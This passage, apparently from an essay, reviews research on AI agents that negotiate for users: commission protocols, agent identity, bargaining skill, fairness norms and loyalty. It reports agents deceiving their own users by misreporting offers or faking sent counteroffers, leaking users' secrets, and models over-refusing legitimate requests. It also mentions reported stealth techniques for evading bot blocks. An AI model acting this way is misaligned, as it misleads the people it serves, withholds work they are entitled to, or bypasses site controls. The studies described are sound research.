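In the paper's model, providers commit to how their AI systems will converse, and the user then talks to them and chooses an action. Collina and colleagues prove that, if one perfectly aligned system could have led the user to the best action, the user does about as well with the misaligned systems in every equilibrium. In another version, the user tests all the systems and then relies on the one that serves them best. The user again does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned system, if the condition on the providers'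 goals holds.

To test whether that condition is realistic, the researchers wrote a prompt to represent a person's values and had a language model reword it up to 100 times. They used each version to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the versions matched the original much better than any single version. Results were similar for film ratings and people's answers to opinion surveys.

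Averaging works best when errors point in different directions, as they mostly do when a prompt is reworded, but commercial biases may all point the same way. Suppose the doctor could also recommend exercise, which neither drug company sells. Averaging the models still adds 1 to each drug and nothing to exercise, so the result is biased towards prescribing a drug. Shopping agents sponsored by rival sellers could likewise cancel out each other's favouritism but share a bias towards spending. If every developer earns 7 from X and 1 from Y, no average of their goals favours Y.

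Competition for customers could still help in that last case. A developer that offered Y would earn 1 from each user it won from a rival, instead of nothing. But this would work only if users noticed that Y gives them 5 instead of 3 and could switch easily. Also, in the model a person makes the final choice after hearing the advice, whereas a shopping agent may complete the purchase itself.

### The developers' case for one protocol

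The developer may have a good reason to prefer X, because A's side gets 10 from it and only 6 from Y. If competition made the developer pass on 4 of its 7 through lower prices, the user would get 7 and the developer would keep 3, so both would be better off than under Y. The user gains from X whenever the developer passes on more than 2, and the developer's preference hurts the user only when it passes on less than that. B still gets 1 however much the developer passes on. A ban on commissions could make users worse off if those commissions pay for a cheap service.

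A uniform protocol also avoids mismatches. Suppose users could pick their own schemes, and half the agents on each side supported only X and the other half only Y. Half of all dealings would fail, and the average total would be 5.25, compared with 10 if everyone used Y. Each extra protocol also costs money to build, test and secure, and users eventually pay part of that cost.

Other people also need protection from users and their agents. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law also covers the third parties an agent deals with, who may need to know whom it represents before they agree to anything. Amazon makes a similar argument about Muse, Meta's agent. It says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It also says shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food-delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Meta says Muse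 can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon has an advertising business to defend, but its security concerns may still be valid. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, cites independent reports that Perplexity used "stealth" techniques to get around systems that block bots.

These arguments support common rules on identity, security and honesty better than they support a common rule on who gets the surplus. Chaffer suggests that the user's authorisation should determine whom an agent acts for, while the platform's permission should separately determine where it may act. A protocol could then require every agent to prove whom it represents without requiring it to accept X. But shops can more easily block an agent that identifies itself, so a common rule on identity would strengthen the shops unless it also limited the grounds on which they could refuse an agent.

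## How much a user's share depends on the agent that bargains

Users can get poor deals if their agent bargains badly, even when its developer takes no commission. Three traits of an agent affect its user's share. *Bargaining skill* is how much surplus the agent wins when it tries to win as much as it can. A *fairness norm* is a division the agent considers acceptable and does not try to improve on. *Loyalty* is whether the agent keeps serving its user when the other side applies pressure or asks for private information.

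A failure in any of the three can produce the same bad price. Suppose an agent sells a car for $12,000 to a buyer who would have paid $14,000. The agent may have misjudged how much the buyer would pay, thought $12,000 was fair, or told the buyer that $12,000 was the seller's minimum.

### The same goods with a stronger or weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long market for 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the answers became their agent's instructions. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone.

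Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus runs determined which goods people exchanged, and in that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. These estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding keen buyers.

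People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because with a sample this small, at least 20 people would have had to prefer the same agent's results for the difference to be statistically significant. But the participants saw the results of all four runs before answering, while an ordinary customer would see only one result and have less to compare it with.

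The different runs used the same people, goods and instructions, so the price gap probably came from the models. Both models came from one developer, which makes a difference in skill the most likely explanation, although Haiku may have been more willing to settle at a price that seemed fair. The participants were volunteers from that developer's staff, and they traded mostly cheap goods with colleagues.

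In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an advantage in the same direction for simulated sales of more expensive products. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba traded with each other, using 50 products from a set of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget.

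The researchers then compared 39 cases in which every pairing they studied had reached a deal. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, the buyer got 6.1 per cent off the retail price. Buyers using one of three weaker models paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more than that discounted price, and sellers using one of the same weaker models received 7 to 14 per cent less.

These percentages are measured against the price, and the same changes can be much larger as shares of the surplus. Suppose an item costs the seller $80, is worth $100 to the buyer and would normally sell for $90. A 2 per cent increase in the price costs the buyer $1.80, which is 9 per cent of the $20 surplus. A 7 per cent decrease costs the seller $6.30, almost a third of the surplus.

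The gap in this experiment reflects more than skill. Some buying agents told the seller their budget, even though their instructions discouraged this, and the seller then raised its price to match, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less. Their average discount was up to nine points smaller for the same products, so a user could lose money just by setting a generous limit. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest agents, exceeded its budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

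Zhu and colleagues did little to tune the prompts, and their "weak" models included GPT-3.5, which was already old in 2025, so two current models might differ less. Expensive properties also have a large effect on the results, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

### When the agents come from different developers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It compares models from different developers, as well as stronger and weaker models from the same developer. A seller that makes goods for $30 each bargains with a buyer that resells them for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but both agents' prompts state how patient each side is.

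Within OpenAI's models, the stronger agent earned more in both roles. The table gives average profits from 240 negotiations for each pairing.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |

Ignoring running costs, each side does better with GPT-5.2 whichever model the other side uses. Upgrading from GPT-5-mini is worth $169 to a buyer facing GPT-5-mini but only $45 to a buyer facing GPT-5.2. If both sides upgrade, total profit rises by about $100, but the buyer ends up with $48 less than if both had kept GPT-5-mini. The $48 difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

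Across developers, a stronger model was not always a better bargainer. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 21 per cent of the surplus when selling to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 34 per cent when selling to GPT-5.2. Gemini kept about 48 per cent on average when selling to the other two flagships. Yet Qwen3-Max could work out a good contract, since two copies of it achieved 98.7 per cent of the possible surplus. As a seller, it tended to ask for its costs plus a modest margin. This could reflect poor bargaining or a norm about what sellers should earn, and the experiment's results don't show which.

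In the study, the patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split and the model's capability for only 8 per cent. But all the factors together explained just 15 per cent of the total variation. The calculation also used only negotiations between copies of the same model, so it can't show how much a user gains from having a more capable agent than the other side. The pairings of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini are better evidence of that.

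Some weak agents also agreed to deals that lost money. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini negotiated, 36 per cent of their deals left one side with an expected loss. None of the three flagship models made such a deal with a copy of itself, but 3 of the 480 deals in which Qwen3-Max sold to another flagship were of this kind. A firm could prevent these losses with a simple program that checks the arithmetic before the agent accepts.

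### Separating skill from fairness norms

When two language models negotiate, one may do well because it is skilled or because the other concedes easily. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by replacing one model with a simulated bargainer whose price limit, urgency and style they controlled. They gave each of 13 models the same 1,800 negotiations. The leading models closed nearly all possible deals but won different amounts of surplus.

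In some tests, the researchers also told the models the simulated bargainer's hidden traits. A model that does much better with this information was probably bad at guessing it. A model that still gets a worse deal than it could have is failing to use the information, or choosing not to. This design measures skill more cleanly than the others, but it can't fully separate poor tactics from a norm against taking too much.

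The supply-chain results show signs of such norms. In the benchmark equilibrium, the buyer gets about 13 per cent of the surplus when it is much less patient than the seller, and about 91 per cent when it is much more patient. Buyers played by the models got 40 and 71 per cent. All nine models moved the split towards equality, which could mean that they prefer even splits or that they don't know how to exploit patience. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 referred to fair splits, while Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus.

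Flagship models from different developers had rival fairness norms, but all 1,440 negotiations between them ended in a deal. The softer agent gave way, and its user got less. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents with conflicting norms often failed to cooperate.

The studies' findings also seem to conflict on how much a user's instructions matter. In Anthropic's market, people who asked their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better results. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. In the supply-chain study, changing the number for a side's patience shifted the split by tens of percentage points. That number was part of the agent's payoff formula, and both agents could see it, whereas a request to be tough mainly affects tone. When delay reduced the buyer's payoff only slightly, the buyer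 earned more with five of the nine models if the prompt understated its patience, so users can't assume that describing their interests accurately will earn them the most.

Studies also appear to conflict on whether it matters who makes the first offer. It had almost no effect on the split in the supply-chain study, but assistants in an earlier market experiment strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Those assistants were choosing between sellers, while the supply-chain agents could deal only with each other.

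### A user who stays involved

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied whether an agent bargains differently when its user takes part. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight models, using the same model on both sides each time. In the basic version, each agent got a written description of its user's preferences. In the other version, one agent had to ask about those preferences. Its user, simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra, could answer questions throughout and had to approve the final deal.

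The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain was 36 per cent in a game about the price of a single item and 26 per cent in one about splitting $100. The gain was not significant in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where the agents also had to find trades that helped both sides. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, 19 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance.

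A user who was present but gave only neutral replies brought no gain. A user who advised the agent at the start and then went quiet brought a gain of 7 per cent. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the user says. But the user in this experiment was a capable language model, so some of the gain may have come from its own bargaining skill, and a busy person might give less useful advice. The experiment also didn't test what happens when both sides have an active user. Both sides couldn't keep their gains, because they were splitting a fixed $100.

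The user's presence also made the agents behave worse. In 14.3 per cent of the games, an agent misled or pressured its own user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, or by claiming to have sent a counteroffer when it hadn't. Bad behaviour towards the other side roughly doubled. Neither kind of bad behaviour was associated with higher payouts, and both persisted when the user gave only neutral replies. Checking only the prices would therefore have missed the agents' disloyalty to their users. A language model identified this disloyalty from the transcripts, so the 14.3 per cent figure depends on its judgement.

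### Keeping the user's secrets

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) directly tests agents' loyalty to their users. In the tests, the other party flatters the agent, rushes it or asks for its user's secrets. In one example, a car owner is asking $15,000 and tells her agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. A disloyal agent reveals the $12,000 figure when the buyer asks for her lowest price.

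An agent could protect every secret by refusing to cooperate with anyone, so the researchers also tested whether it carried out its user's reasonable requests. Nine of 13 models failed at most about a fifth of these tests. Three failed 54 to 75 per cent, mainly because they refused legitimate requests, such as summarising the user's own notes. GPT-5 was one of these three, which suggests that a generally capable model can still represent its user badly.

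Li and Shi tried both a prompt with seven loyalty rules and a method for training smaller models. With both, fewer leaks meant more refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and handle other disputes for customers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had better results from training. Their method has four steps:

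1. The agent replies to a message from the other side.
2. A second model, which has not seen the user's private information, tries to work it out from the reply.
3. Judge models score how much it recovered and how far the reply advanced the user's task.
4. The agent's reward is the task score minus half the leakage score.

After training, models with 8 billion parameters leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single exchanges, and their task scores rose by up to 11 points. The researchers also trained the agents to base decisions on evidence the user had authorised, even when the other side added fake endorsements or false urgency. This raised their accuracy by up to 29 points. GPT-5.5, a much larger model without this training, revealed a user's budget in a rental negotiation.

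These results don't disprove the trade-off, because the small models started out weak and could improve on both measures before reaching any limit. The second model also didn't learn during training, and a cleverer opponent might extract more over a long conversation. Both studies measure loyalty better than the price experiments do, but neither measures how much money a leak costs the user.

### Unequal access to good agents

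*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways access to agents can be unequal. Some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some have fewer. The bargaining experiments mostly concern differences in quality. The number of agents could matter too, since a firm with a hundred agents can question a hundred suppliers in the time a person with one agent waits for a single reply.

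A business can also more easily justify paying for a better agent. Suppose a stronger model costs an extra $20 a month and saves a buyer $2.45 per purchase, as Opus did. A person would need to make nine purchases a month to recover the cost, while a shop making thousands of sales would recover it almost at once.

Sharp and colleagues also describe how agents could reduce inequality. People who dislike haggling or lack the time to compare prices could leave both to an agent, and falling costs could make a good enough agent available to almost everyone. Equal access would still not guarantee equal results, because some people are better at telling an agent what they want. In Anthropic's market, one person's agent bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned.

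### What changes when agents can read each other

In all these experiments, the agents negotiated in words or numbers. The results show what can happen when no shared rule settles the split and each agent has to argue for its user. They don't show which of schemes X, Y and Z developers would adopt, because the agents could not inspect each other's code or submit binding programs, as players in a program game can.

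Bargaining skill should matter less once developers have fixed the programs, because persuasion can't change the output of a program that only plays X. If both sides' programs apply the same fairness rule to the same payoff table, a more capable model can't get its user a larger share at that stage. It could still help earlier, by accurately working out what each scheme is worth to its user. A less loyal model could harm its user at that earlier stage by entering the wrong numbers in the table.

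Readable code also makes secrets harder to keep. If the car owner's program accepts any offer at or above her minimum of $12,000, a buyer who can read it will offer exactly $12,000. She would do better with a program that accepts nothing below $13,000, although she would then lose any buyer whose limit was between the two figures. Both sides could instead give their limits to a trusted program that reveals only the final price, but each would then have a reason to misstate its limit.
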